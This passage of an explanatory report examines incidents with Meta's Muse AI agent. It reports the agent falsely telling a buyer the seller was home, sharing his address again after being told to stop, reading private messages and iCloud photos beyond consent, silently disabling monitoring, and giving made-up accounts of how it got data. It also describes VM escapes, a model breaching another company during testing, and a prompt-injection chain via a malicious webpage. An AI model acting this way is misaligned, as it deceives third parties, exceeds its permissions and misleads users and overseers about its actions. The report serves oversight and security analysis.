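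"Allow Always" presumably created a policy for Marketplace replies. If so, every message to Usman matched that policy. The Sentinel would not have caught this, and Meta could truthfully report that its controls had worked.

#### One question at the right moment

More approval prompts would not necessarily have helped. Suppose ten people ask about a keyboard, each conversation takes three replies, and two conversations end in an offer worth taking. Approving every reply would mean 30 requests and lead to approval fatigue, while approving only the deals would mean two. In Robb's case, a single request could have covered nearly everything that mattered: "A buyer offers $10 and wants to come tonight. Should Muse accept and send your address?"

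PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* notes that Muse already asks before it sends an email or spends money. The keyboard deal involved no email, and the user was receiving money, not spending it. The designers could easily have missed that such a deal was sensitive if they were mainly thinking about what Muse might buy. But for a person who sells things from home, agreeing to a visit is a bigger step than most purchases.

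Finer permissions would also help. Axios reported at the launch that users can narrow Muse's permissions in several ways, but Robb says the Marketplace prompt let him approve only one message or all of them. It had no obvious option for letting Muse answer questions but not close deals. Arntz suggests that users also check who can receive what an agent sends, because "anyone who messages me" is a very different audience from people the user has approved. The difference is especially large on Marketplace, where most people who write to a seller are strangers.

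#### Saying that Robb was at home

The claim that Robb was at home is a different kind of failure, and no reading of the permission excuses it. He had asked Muse to sound human, which is an instruction about tone. A human assistant would not take it as a reason to lie about where their employer was.

Muse may have answered this way because language models learn from human writing to produce replies that fit the situation. A seller would normally answer "Yep I'm here!" to a buyer who writes that he is downstairs, and "got tied up" is a common excuse for missing someone. Both replies would be natural coming from Robb, but they can be false if nobody has checked where he is. Muse called the message an "auto-reply" in its summary, so it might instead have been a canned response. Either way, Muse made a factual claim about Robb without checking it.

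A better model might not invent Robb's whereabouts, and Meta has trained Muse Wonder not to share private information. But a model may still send buyers an address that it treats as approved by the user.

### The address went out again

After the failed sale, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him and to stop giving out his address. He then asked some friends to pose as buyers. "And it literally gave my address out to five people," he told the Guardian.

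This is the most troubling part of his account, and it has received less attention than the keyboard sale. Robb had told the agent directly and unambiguously what he wanted, so this failure can't be blamed on a badly worded prompt, as the original disclosure can. Nobody came to harm because he ran the test with friends, but a user who did not think to run one would have believed the problem was fixed.

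Meta has not published the records of these conversations, and several explanations are possible. Muse might have lost track of the instruction or failed to follow it. Or, if "Allow Always" covered a ready-made reply that contained the address, telling Muse to stop may not have changed the template or the permission. An instruction typed in the chat goes to the model, but a standing permission is stored in the software around it. Users have no reason to know this and would expect "stop sharing my address" to override anything they agreed to earlier. A well-designed agent would either withdraw the permission or tell them where to withdraw it.

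Robb is the only source for the figure of five, but the test is simple enough that Meta could easily confirm or refute the figure from its logs.

### The buyer thought he was talking to Robb

Usman told the Guardian that he believed throughout that he was dealing with Robb. Nothing in the conversation suggested otherwise, as the messages came from Robb's account and were written in the first person, in the casual style Robb had requested. As far as Usman knew, Robb had haggled with him, invited him over, insisted he was home and then refused to come down.

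Usman had agreed to none of this, whereas Robb had chosen to try an experimental product and had seen a permission screen, even if he misread it. Usman lost an evening to an agent he had never heard of, then gave Robb a bad rating for what the agent had done. Strangers on Marketplace use ratings to decide whom to trust, so unlabelled agents make ratings less useful for everyone else too.

Robb had assumed that buyers would see a label. Meta owns Marketplace, Muse and Messenger, and when people talk to Meta AI, the company's chatbot, the app makes that obvious. "But Muse is doing something else," he told the Guardian. "It's almost imitating me." His expectation was reasonable, because Meta controls both ends of a Marketplace conversation and could label the agent's messages. An agent that sends email through another company's service can only identify itself in the text of the message.

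Executives have assistants who answer email in their name, and few recipients feel deceived. But recipients usually understand that the assistant knows the executive's diary and that the executive will stand by what the assistant agrees to. Robb could not stand by a deal he had never heard of. A recipient who knows that an agent is writing can allow for the possibility that the seller doesn't know about the deal, perhaps by getting the seller's own confirmation before driving across town with his family.

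A label would lead some buyers to ignore sellers who use an agent. Others would try to exploit the agent by giving it odd instructions until it agreed to a silly price or revealed something private. Sellers might reasonably prefer not to disclose that they use one. But anyone who wants to manipulate agents on Marketplace can already write to many listings and see which ones respond. Hiding the agent does little to stop them, and it misleads ordinary buyers. At the least, an agent that writes under someone's name should not make claims about where that person is or what they have been doing unless it has grounds for them.

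### What Meta has said it will change

Robb says Meta told him it would make the Marketplace permission clearer. On 20 October, more than three weeks after the sale, EconoTimes still described this as something Meta intended to do.

A clearer prompt could help a lot if it warned sellers that Muse will accept offers and send strangers the pickup address without checking again. "Allow Always" describes only how often Muse will ask. With that warning, many people would choose differently or enter a nearby café instead of their home. This would address the misunderstanding that started the case, but it would not make Muse obey a minimum price or a later instruction to stop. It also would not help buyers, who never see the prompt. Robb described a change to the seller's permission, not a label on Muse's messages.

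Until then, users have to do much of the work themselves. Arntz advises people to give an agent only the access a task requires, to leave automatic sending off if they only want help with writing, and to arrange sales in a public place. This is sensible, but a seller who follows all of it gives up much of what Meta advertises. Robb has disconnected Muse from most of his apps and is trying a competing agent, Grok Bot. He expects companies to fine-tune these products and says he would consider turning Muse back on.

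## Messages and notifications read on users' Macs

Robb accepted that he had given Muse a permission but disputed how far it went, whereas Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, says he refused one. In September 2026, within days of the Mac app's release, Muse, then running on Muse Spark, sent Aten a notification that drew on his private text messages. Meta replied that Muse cannot read messages on a Mac unless the user has turned on two separate settings.

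The writer, columnist and tester mentioned by different outlets are all the same person, Aten, so the September evidence about Macs rests mainly on one account. In November, however, Reuters showed that Muse can access message text on a Mac by a route that Meta's reply to Aten had not mentioned.

### What Aten says happened

Aten was talking about the new iPhones with Stephen Robles, his co-host on the podcast Primary Technology. Moments later, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse sent him a push notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to put together research for it. Muse also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday.

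"I never gave it permission to read my messages," he wrote, adding that he remembered explicitly choosing not to. MacDailyNews' *Apple to tighten Mac prompts when AI agents seek full-disk access* (2026) reports that he also believed he had left off Full Disk Access, a macOS setting that lets a program read almost everything on the computer.

When Aten asked Muse how it knew, it said it had read his notifications. His complaint later grew, and *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) describes it as a claim that Muse accessed and uploaded his Messages database, the file in which Apple's Messages app keeps its conversations. That database can hold years of messages from both sides, whereas a notification shows one incoming message, often only its first lines.

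Muse could have gotten what it revealed from either source. It needed only two facts, that iPhones had come up and that an editor wanted a column by Monday, and two or three incoming messages could have contained both. If Muse had mentioned something from last year, the database would be a much more likely source.

In a second column, which Heer quotes, Aten wrote that he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages", but when he checked Muse's settings afterwards, the connection was on. Either he had agreed to it and forgotten, or something other than Aten had changed the setting. Heer finds the story confusing because Aten does not clearly describe the circumstances.

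### What a Mac permission covers

iPhones and iPads run each app in a sandbox, which by default prevents it from reading data inside other apps. Macs are more open. Apple writes in its security guide that since version 10.15, macOS has enforced a model in which apps need the user's consent to reach files. Full Disk Access replaces most of those separate consents with a single one.

Apple says such a broad permission exists because backup programs have to copy everything, but much other software uses it too. Mac developer Michael Tsai explains in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026) that nearly all of his apps rely on it, often to work around a missing or broken Apple interface. His spam filter needs access to the user's mail but not to their text messages or browsing history. The permission covers all three because Apple offers no narrower version.

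If someone turns on Full Disk Access so that Muse can find a lost invoice, macOS will also let the app open the message database. Any limit on reading that database would then come from Meta's software, not macOS. The list of connectors in Muse shows only the services the user has linked, and macOS may allow the app to read far more.

Other permissions can expose an app's contents without opening any of its files:

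| Permission | Ordinary purpose | What an agent could read with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access (Mac) | Backing up the whole computer | Files, mail, messages and browsing history |
| Accessibility (Mac) | Helping people with disabilities operate the computer | Text in other apps' windows |
| Screenshots (Mac) | Capturing an image of the screen | Anything visible, including an open chat |
| Notification access (Android) | Passing alerts to another app or device | The text of incoming messages, if the alert shows it |

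End-to-end encryption, which Signal and Apple's Messages both use, does not help much here. It stops anyone from reading a message on its way between two devices, but the recipient's device has to decrypt the message so the recipient can read it. Fortune (2026) reported a similar complaint in August about ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages. A critic compared the plugin to spyware because another program can read the decrypted text even if the encryption remains intact.

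### Meta's denial and a developer's test

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, replied to Aten on X at the end of September that the Messages integration is optional. Muse can read the content of messages only if the user enables both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector, and the user can revoke the permission at any time.

Manton Reece, who makes the blogging app Micro.blog, tested part of this claim. His Mac app, like Muse, runs outside a sandbox. In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), he describes adding code to the app that tried to open the Messages database on his own computer, but macOS blocked it. He then tried to control another program that already had Full Disk Access, as a clever agent might. macOS showed a prompt asking him to confirm, which he thinks Aten would have noticed.

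Reece's test is good evidence that Muse needs Full Disk Access to open the database. It can't show what happened to the connector, because Meta's app, not macOS, controls that switch. Reece is "pretty confident" that Muse doesn't read the database without permission, but he thinks no technical evidence from Meta will reassure people who remember its earlier privacy violations.

Jeff Johnson, another commentator Tsai quotes, says Aten granted Full Disk Access and "refuses to admit it, to the public or even to himself".

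Full Disk Access would be hard to grant by accident. Tsai explains that an app cannot request it through a standard pop-up, as it can for contacts. The user has to add the app to a list deep in System Settings, usually by following the app's instructions. Still, someone following a setup guide can do this without realising that the permission covers text messages. Robb remembered granting it but misunderstood what it covered, and Aten may have done something similar.

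If Muse did read the database, Full Disk Access was almost certainly on. It is still unclear whether Aten knowingly enabled the connector. *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, sensibly argues that Meta should contact Aten directly and find out how this could have happened, instead of only denying that it did.

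### Reading Signal without a connector

Meta staff raised a related complaint. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published on 18 November, reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her on her personal phone to answer her sister on Signal. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," she wrote. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android. He had found this out after Muse started chats about apps he had never connected.

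Reuters then tried to reproduce the access with help from Signal employees and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that researches the social effects of AI. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, it read them from the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used the accessibility and screenshot tools together. Both times it bypassed the connector system and relied on permissions from the initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*).

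These tests took place after Meta released Muse Wonder, but the reports do not identify the model used. The permissions belong to the app and operating system, so they matter whichever model Muse uses.

The Mac test shows what Muse can do when asked, but not whether it reads Signal on a Mac unprompted. Muse did give the reminder about the sister's message without being asked, but on a phone.

Even so, the test weakens Stone's assurance without directly contradicting it, since he was talking about Apple's Messages and the testers used Signal. If Muse can read a Signal window through accessibility tools and screenshots, it could probably read an open Messages window the same way. Stone is probably right about the stored database but too sweeping about message content in general. Aten's messages could have reached Muse this way if he had allowed accessibility access and screenshots during setup,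 though nothing public shows that he had.

Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that the examples were "isolated incidents" and that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. The claim about permissions may be literally true of the Mac test, since the testers had presumably approved the accessibility and screenshot settings. It is harder to reconcile with an Android permission that a Meta employee said was on by default. It is also not clear that someone who lets an agent see the screen to fill in a form has agreed to let it read their Signal messages.

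The finer permissions that Meta described to Axios at the launch do little for someone whose messages Muse reaches without a connector. OpenAI limits ChatGPT's Messages plugin differently, saying that it opens messages only when the user specifically asks for information from them, according to Fortune. Under that rule, Muse could not have sent Aten its suggestion, even with every setting on. It would also lose some of the ability to act unprompted that Meta advertises.

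### Why Muse's own explanation is weak evidence

Reece thinks Muse clearly made up its first explanation, which was that it had read Aten's notifications. TechRadar went further and wrote that the tool lied. A lie requires an intention to deceive, and a wrong answer from a language model is not enough to show that intention.

As in Robb's case, Muse may have given a plausible explanation without consulting any record. For example, a background job might read some messages and send the user a suggestion. If the user later opens a chat and asks, "How did you know that?", the model that answers may have only the suggestion and the chat to work from, not the list of tools the background job called. It can still give a convincing answer, whether or not it is true, because it has learned from a lot of writing about how apps work. "I saw it in your notifications" is plausible because an assistant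 app might read notifications, and Muse does so on Android.

A question such as "Did you read my notifications?" can also suggest the answer, and Muse may change its answer when the user objects. A changed answer or an apology therefore doesn't show that Muse was hiding something or did anything wrong.

Muse can also appear to have read private data when it hasn't. One Meta employee was chatting with it about weather and tides for fishing when it added that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the figures belonged to someone else. Reuters could not establish whether they were real. In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it seemed to respond by hallucinating messages. He wrote that these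 messages "unfortunately bias towards the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. Roberts said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them.

Aten's account is fairly strong evidence that Muse had some access to his messages. Muse referred to an actual conversation he was having and to a message his editor had actually sent, and hallucinating both would be a remarkable coincidence. Muse's answer, however, is weak evidence about how it got that access.

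A record of the tool calls, from Meta's servers or Muse's audit trail, would be much better evidence if it is complete. Tsai points out that macOS gives users no way to see what an app did with Full Disk Access. In a dispute like Aten's, the user mostly has his memory and some screenshots, while Meta is more likely to have the logs. Reece writes that it is "really hard to go back in time" and work out what went wrong.

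### Apple's changes to macOS

On 2 October, while the argument was still going on, Apple told developers that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed people's files, mail and messages "without users’ full knowledge and understanding". It promised extra controls so that users could grant this access only through "very explicit user action", and said the risks would grow as agents became more capable. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, notes that Apple did not name anyone. Heer reads Apple's post as a clear response to Aten's claim, and Reuters also linked the two.

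Details followed in mid-November with a test version of macOS 27.3. MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) reports that Apple will split a setting called Device Control and Data Access in two so that users can see more clearly what they are permitting. *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (Pandey, 2026) describes app-by-app permissions and stronger warnings before a user grants Full Disk Access.

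Permissions for individual apps would help most, because a user could then let Muse into a documents folder and keep it out of Messages. Warnings would help people who don't know what the setting covers, but not someone who reads the warning, accepts it for a good reason and later finds the agent using the access for something else. They would also hinder other software. Heer gives Full Disk Access to several ordinary tools and worries that Apple might restrict it to backup programs. Gruber hopes that expert users will still be able to accept a sufficiently scary warning and keep using their tools as before.

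### People with confidential contacts

For most people, an agent that reads a chat about iPhones is unsettling. For a journalist, the same access could identify a source.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit that trains journalists in digital security, discussed Aten's case in its newsletter on 30 September. In *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, Martin Shelton warns that Muse needs wide-ranging permissions to do its job and that Meta uses people's interactions with it for training by default. He writes that this access does not mean Muse will do exactly what its user wants, and cites Aten's messages and Robb's keyboard sale as examples of this unpredictability.

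That is more useful to a reporter than the argument about which switch Aten pressed. A reporter who has promised a source confidentiality needs to know in advance what Muse will read, and neither its settings nor its explanations have reliably shown this. The safest course is to keep confidential conversations off any computer or Android phone that runs Muse. Leaving the Messages connector off is not enough, since the Reuters testers got Signal messages without using a connector.

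A reporter who still wants Muse on the same Mac can at least check System Settings to see which apps have Full Disk Access, have accessibility permissions or can record the screen. On Android, turning off Muse's notification access should block the access that Meta's employees found, and hiding message previews should limit what any app can read in an alert. The source has to take the same precautions, because the messages are also on the source's devices.

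## Security problems found before Muse launched

Robb and Aten had trouble with Muse after its release, but Meta's staff had found other problems before the launch, some of which later became public. Employees who tried the agent in their own lives described its failures in internal posts, including one that exposed private photos. Engineers found flaws in the virtual machines, and at least one flaw could have let an ordinary user into Meta's internal databases.

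These problems all predate Muse Wonder. The employees were presumably testing Muse on a version of Muse Spark, but the flaws in the virtual machines did not depend on the model.

### What employees reported

Reuters first reported the employees' complaints on 8 September, the day of the launch. Paul, who later investigated Muse's access to Signal, had seen internal posts by staff testing the agent, including some written that week. The article describes four posts and gives no total.

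One of the four was praise from an employee who had found Muse so useful for arranging a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that they called it "the third participant". The other three were complaints, only one of which involved private data.

In that case, someone asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. The agent got around its guardrails and exposed personal photos from iCloud, Apple's online storage service, that it didn't need for the task. A photo library can easily include passport scans and medical documents. Paul does not say who saw the photos. If they appeared only in their owner's chat, Muse overstepped but did not leak them to a stranger.

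Another complaint, about data uploaded without authorisation, probably refers to the birthday photos. NDTV's *Meta's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails* includes it, reproducing what looks like an earlier version of the Reuters story. That version opens its account of the tests by mentioning holiday planning, unexplained disconnections and "uploading sensitive information without permission". It then describes the individual posts, and only the one about the birthday photos fits the upload. Listing the photos and the upload separately may therefore count one incident twice. The word "uploading" also suggests that the photos left their owner's account, but the fuller version of the story doesn't use it.

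The complaint about monitoring came after an employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other things that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without mentioning them, and at times disabled the monitoring "for no apparent reason". It did not turn off any of Meta's safety checks, and no private data was at risk. The employee could have missed some tickets, but a silent failure like this would matter more to someone relying on Muse to watch for fraud warnings from their bank.

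The last complaint came from Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. He kept getting logged out, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

Meta did not respond to Reuters' questions about these incidents. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, told Reuters in a discussion of safety in general that it was "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake", but that Meta had designed every part of the system to be as safe, secure and private as it could.

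Some of Meta's later replies concern other reports. Roberts' phrase "isolated incidents" referred to examples from the posts that Paul reviewed in November, all written after Muse's debut. Meta also emailed TechCrunch about the November story. Сизов (2026) quotes the email in *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*. In it, a spokesperson says that the whole point of employee testing is to get feedback, and that staff have access to different versions of Muse from the public.

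That defence arguably suits the September reports better than the November ones. Companies give unfinished software to their staff to find failures before the public does, and a photo leak during testing is much better than one after release. But some of the posts date from the week of the launch, when Meta had almost no time left to fix a problem and test the result. Meta has not said whether the public version could expose photos in the same way.

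### What a VM escape would put at risk

The employees described an agent that misused its access to one person's accounts. The flaws Koebler reported on 5 October were in the barrier between that person's virtual machine and everything outside it.

One physical server, called the host, can run many virtual machines (VMs). Muse's hosts use KVM, a part of Linux that divides the server's hardware among the VMs and is supposed to isolate each one. In a VM escape, code inside one VM gets past that isolation and reaches the host or other VMs on it.

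According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, a security alert about one such flaw, an attacker who takes over the host can also take over every virtual machine on it, or crash the server and knock them all offline. With Muse, a takeover would expose other users' files and credentials. Meta's inner container would not protect them, because the attacker would control the host it runs on.

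Code that escaped from a Muse virtual machine could also put Meta's own databases at risk, because it would be running on the host, a server inside Meta's network that needs connections to other Meta systems. Koebler writes that Muse's virtual machines connect to Meta's critical infrastructure but are supposed to be isolated from it. An attacker on the public internet would first have to get into Meta's network, while escaped code would already be there. Internal systems may also accept requests from a company server that they would refuse from an outside computer. According to Koebler's source and internal documents, at least one flaw could have let a normal Muse user get data from sensitive internal databases this way.

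The databases could be the more serious problem. An attacker who took over a host could reach only the users whose machines were on that server, but a company database might hold information about far more people, including some who have never installed Muse. How much more serious depends on which databases they were, and Koebler does not identify them. Meta evidently considers flaws of this kind very serious, since it reserves its top bounty for them.

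Meta had less experience with this kind of risk than its size suggests, because for most of its history its servers ran Meta's own programs. Someone who posts a picture on Facebook only gives Meta data to process, whereas every Muse user gets a computer to run software on. In an internal post, three Meta executives called hosting and running agents on behalf of users "a fundamentally different paradigm".

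The agent might also try to escape its virtual machine without any help from its user. The same post gives "heightened awareness of agentic safety issues" as one reason for the work on Muse's security. Shortly before, in August, Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta model had shown unexpected autonomous behaviour during cybersecurity testing, and that Meta was investigating. Axios later reported that the model had breached another company after a contractor gave it internet access. This happened in an internal evaluation and did not involve Muse's users, but it gave Meta a good reason to make sure that the virtual machines could contain a misbehaving agent as well as a malicious customer.

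### The link to a Linux flaw from July

Several of the flaws were in the Linux virtualisation software that Muse runs on. At least one was related to Januscape, a flaw that had become public in July. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) described Januscape on 8 July as a threat to cloud platforms because it let an untrusted virtual machine gain full control of its host. As in Muse's case, the boundary between the machine and the host had failed. Januscape had gone unnoticed for 16 years, and SC Media reports that it affected servers with Intel or AMD processors, which make up most of the market.

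Meta can hardly take all the blame for a weakness in software that much of the industry uses. It is harder to judge how quickly the company reacted, because "related to" could mean two things. Meta began its hardening work on 27 August, about seven weeks after the Ars Technica article. If its servers still had the July flaw, the company was slow to fix a well-publicised problem. If engineers had instead found a similar flaw nearby, Meta looks much better, because a discovery like Januscape often prompts people to look for others like it.

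The executives' post gives "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" as the other reason for the work, which fits the second explanation a little better. The phrase probably means that people had reported an unusual number of flaws that would allow a breakout, either in Muse or in KVM generally, rather than that attackers had been breaking out of Muse.

### The hardening push

Koebler reports that the flaws were serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg. Several security teams worked nights and weekends to fix them, starting on 27 August, 12 days before the launch. Most of the public detail comes from a post to Meta's core infrastructure team on 18 September, ten days after the launch, in which executives Surupa Biswas, Francois Richard and Josh Barry called the work a "mad dash".

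Besides fixing individual flaws, the teams reduced what Muse's agents could reach and restricted which network destinations the hosts could contact. These restrictions may turn out to be the most useful part of the work, because an attacker who finds a new way out of the virtual machine still can't use the host to reach a database it is blocked from contacting. They do less to protect other users on the same server, whose virtual machines an attacker could reach without using the network. The restrictions also suggest that until late August, Muse's hosts could reach more of Meta's network than they needed to.

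According to the post, the push took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Only two weekends fell between 27 August and the launch, so Meta was probably still strengthening Muse's defences when the first users connected their inboxes. The known escapes may already have been closed by then, as Koebler writes that the teams worked to fix them in the run-up to the launch. The later work may have been extra precautions.

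### The dispute over the launch date

Koebler notes that a security push like this is "not necessarily unusual" before a major launch, but his anonymous source at Meta thinks this one went badly wrong. The source felt that Meta had asked the security teams for hot fixes (urgent patches made outside the normal release process) as fast as possible and without delaying Muse. The source described the result as "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and added that many senior engineers believe it is "inevitable we're going to have a massive data breach" because of the agent.

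Shah told Reuters that Meta had already delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. The Information reported that Meta then aimed to finish internal testing by the end of June, according to Reuters' *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Meta delays the release to improve security |
| End of June | Meta's target for finishing internal tests |
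| 8 July | Ars Technica reports the Linux flaw |
| 27 August | The hardening push begins |
| 2 September | Alexandr Wang tells Axios that Meta has "not yet had to pause" work over safety |
| 8 September | Muse launches in the United States |
| 18 September | Three executives describe the push in an internal post |
| 5 October | Koebler reports the VM escapes |

This was arguably normal security work. Complex software always has flaws, and a company that finds none before a launch probably hasn't looked very hard. Meta found some and assigned several teams to them before the public could use the product. Some of the flaws came from Linux, so better code in Muse would not have prevented them. The delay in April also shows that Meta was willing to postpone the launch for security at least once.

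The schedule is harder to defend, because less than two weeks before the launch Meta was still dealing with a danger in its own most serious category. Engineers can write a patch in a few days, but they need longer to check that it covers every variation of a flaw and does not break something else. A few more weeks would have let the teams finish this work before millions of people gave Muse access to their accounts.

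Wang's remark on 2 September, six days into the push, was about the safety of powerful models in development. The remark doesn't conflict with this, because an infrastructure team can work weekends without anyone pausing a model. He also said that Meta had meaningfully increased its investment in safety. Shah made a more relevant comment at the launch, when he said the work since April had allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar" for release. Muse may well have met that bar while the hardening continued, but a minimum is a modest standard for an agent that reads people's email.

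Internal documents and posts support the source's claims that the flaws existed, that access to databases was possible and that the work was urgent. Calling the protections half-baked is the source's own judgement, and only the source has reported the views of "many senior engineers". The prediction of an inevitable breach has no time limit, so it can't be proven wrong. Still, someone close to the work may know better than a company spokesperson how thorough the fixes were.

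Other figures make it plausible that Meta's teams were stretched. Paul reported at the launch that major technical and security incidents at Meta had risen 40% from the previous year because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents, and that staff were spending 70% more time dealing with incidents. These figures cover the whole company and don't measure the quality of the fixes in Muse.

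Meta told Koebler that it was "proud of the work we've done to make it safe, secure and private". According to Europa Press' *Meta corrigió vulnerabilidades halladas en su agente Muse con parches urgentes* (2026), Meta also said that it had strengthened Muse through extensive internal testing, simulated attacks and its bug bounty, and that this work continues. In the statement as the two outlets report it, Meta does not dispute that the escapes existed or respond to the charge that the launch date came first.

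On balance, Meta deserves credit for finding the flaws, but its decision to keep the launch date looks risky. One anonymous account is not enough to show that the fixes were poor. Outside researchers have found other flaws in Muse since the launch, but those do not show that the virtual machine repairs failed.

There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the escapes. Before 8 September, only Meta's staff and selected researchers could use Muse, so outside attackers had little opportunity to exploit them if the fixes were complete by then. But if a hot fix left a gap, anyone in the United States with a free account could have looked for it from the first day.

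## Security flaws reported by outside researchers

Outside researchers made three disclosures about Muse between 21 and 25 September 2026, within three weeks of its launch. Two more followed in October and November. The headlines are easy to confuse because most mention both a flaw in Muse and exposed private data. Muse ran on Muse Spark at the time of the September reports. Reports of the later two do not identify the model, but those flaws were in the software around the model, so switching to Muse Wonder would not have fixed them.

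### Which reports describe the same flaw

The "zero-day" in the headlines of 22 September is the flaw in the Mac app that Wardle had made public the day before. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known before the software's maker has had time to fix it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*, wrote that Meta had not yet commented or issued a patch. Later that day, Gonzales (2026), in *Meta Muse Flaw Exposed Mac Users*, reported that Meta had patched the flaw, so the earlier article is out of date on this point.

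The bug-bounty report concerns a different flaw from Wardle's. The Information revealed it on 25 September, and according to Reuters it was new to the public. Wardle's flaw had been in the news for four days by then. James' export of Muse's file system, published on 22 September, is separate from both. He asked for files from his own session, and no attacker was involved.

In November, the security firm NebuSec described a chain of several flaws. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) distinguishes this chain from the Mac flaw, because NebuSec broke into the cloud system while Wardle's attack began on the user's computer. NebuSec's work may be related to the bounty report, since both describe an attacker getting into a user's virtual machine, and neither the bounty researcher's name nor the technical details are public. But no published report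 links the two, so it makes sense to count them separately.

Unlike the flaws described above, the VM escapes that Koebler reported could have let code move from a virtual machine into Meta's own systems.

| | Mac app flaw | File-system export | Bug-bounty flaw | Shared chats | NebuSec's chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Patrick Wardle | Peter James | An unnamed outside researcher | Outside researchers | NebuSec |
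| Made public (2026) | 21 September | 22 September | 25 September | 20 October | 20 November |
| Data at risk | Whatever Muse could reach, including a linked iPhone's location | Meta's internal documentation and code; James' own memory files, logs and SSH keys | Emails and files in a user's virtual machine | Shared conversations, some with internal company documents | Chats and memories, then files and stored credentials |
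| What the user had to do | Have malware on the Mac | Ask Muse for the files | Not public | Share a chat | Have Muse open a malicious page |
| Meta's severity rating | Not public | Not public | SEV-2 at first | Not public | Not public |
| Patched? | Yes, within a day | Unclear | Unclear; Meta added a warning | Meta suspended sharing by 20 October | Yes, before publication, according to NebuSec |
| Evidence of use | Wardle's demonstration only | No attack involved | None reported | Researchers opened 6,800 chats | Laboratory demonstration; earlier use unknown |

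Coverage of the Muse Wonder launch on 12 October that mentions a patched flaw in Muse without naming it could refer to the Mac app flaw, which Meta fixed in September, or to the VM escapes, which had become public a week before the launch. The shared chats and NebuSec's chain were not yet public.

### The hidden setting in the Mac app

Wardle's attack captured the app's authentication token through an undocumented setting, according to Columbus. Because the malware had to be on the Mac already, Meta executive David Singleton classed the flaw as a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit. In a local privilege escalation, a program already on a computer gains powers it should not have.

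The flaw was more serious than that description suggests, though the description is fair. Ordinary malware on a Mac still needs the owner's consent to open many kinds of private data. This attack needed no special macOS permissions because it took over an agent that already had them from the user. Wardle demonstrated this by having a hijacked Muse session report the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it, without infecting the phone.

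Getting malware onto the Mac may not be hard either. Wardle pointed out that an attacker could trick someone into pasting in a harmful command, for example with a web page that pretends to fix an error. Such an attack is technically local even if the attacker is somewhere else.

Meta removed the setting from the released version of the app, and Wardle confirmed the fix the next day. The setting was probably left over from development, and ordinary users had no need for it.

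Waichulis (2026), in *Security Bite*, notes that Meta had spent the previous two weeks promoting Muse's security, citing the virtual machine, the Sentinel and the bounties. The flaw was in a Mac app that Meta had released four days earlier, so the virtual machine and the Sentinel did not fail here.

### The bug-bounty report and its severity rating

Less is known about the flaw that The Information revealed. An internal incident report described it as a way for an attacker to get into a user's dedicated virtual machine.

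Meta initially rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest level on its five-point scale, which it typically uses for incidents with significant impact. Companies usually use such scales to rank how badly an incident is affecting them and their users, and the worst possible outcome is only one factor. A flaw that could give a stranger access to someone's inbox could therefore rank below an outage that locks out millions of people, if nobody has exploited the flaw and an attacker has to target people one at a time.

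Reuters' word "initially" implies that Meta later changed the rating. A downgrade to SEV-3, the next level down, could mean that engineers had found the attack harder to carry out than it first seemed, or that they had contained the problem, so it was no longer urgent. Only the first would make the original flaw less serious, so a lower rating is weak evidence that users had been safe. Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

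Reuters reports that Meta was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse, but does not mention a patch. Meta may well have fixed the flaw before The Information wrote about it, since private reports are meant to give companies time to do so. If Meta relied on the warning alone, the flaw presumably required the user to do something that the warning could discourage.

### What a warning can do about a technical flaw

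A warning can help if an attack depends on the user's choice. Before someone shares a chat, for instance, Muse could warn that strangers may be able to find the page, and some people would then decide not to share it. A warning about pasting commands from web pages might stop a few infections of the kind Wardle described.

Warnings to users can do very little against an attack like NebuSec's. If a user asks Muse to save a recipe from a malicious page as a PDF, the page looks normal, no approval request appears, and the user gets the PDF. Muse could warn the user about that specific page only if it had already detected the attack, in which case it should block the page instead. A general warning not to open untrustworthy pages would be useless to people who want an agent to browse the web for them.

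AI browsers raise many of the same problems as Muse. Stav Cohen, who leads AI security research at Zenity, told people using these browsers to assume that the agent will be hijacked and to take away everything it does not need, according to Notebookcheck. The article also advises against relying on pop-ups that ask for permission, because an attack had got past that safeguard in Claude.

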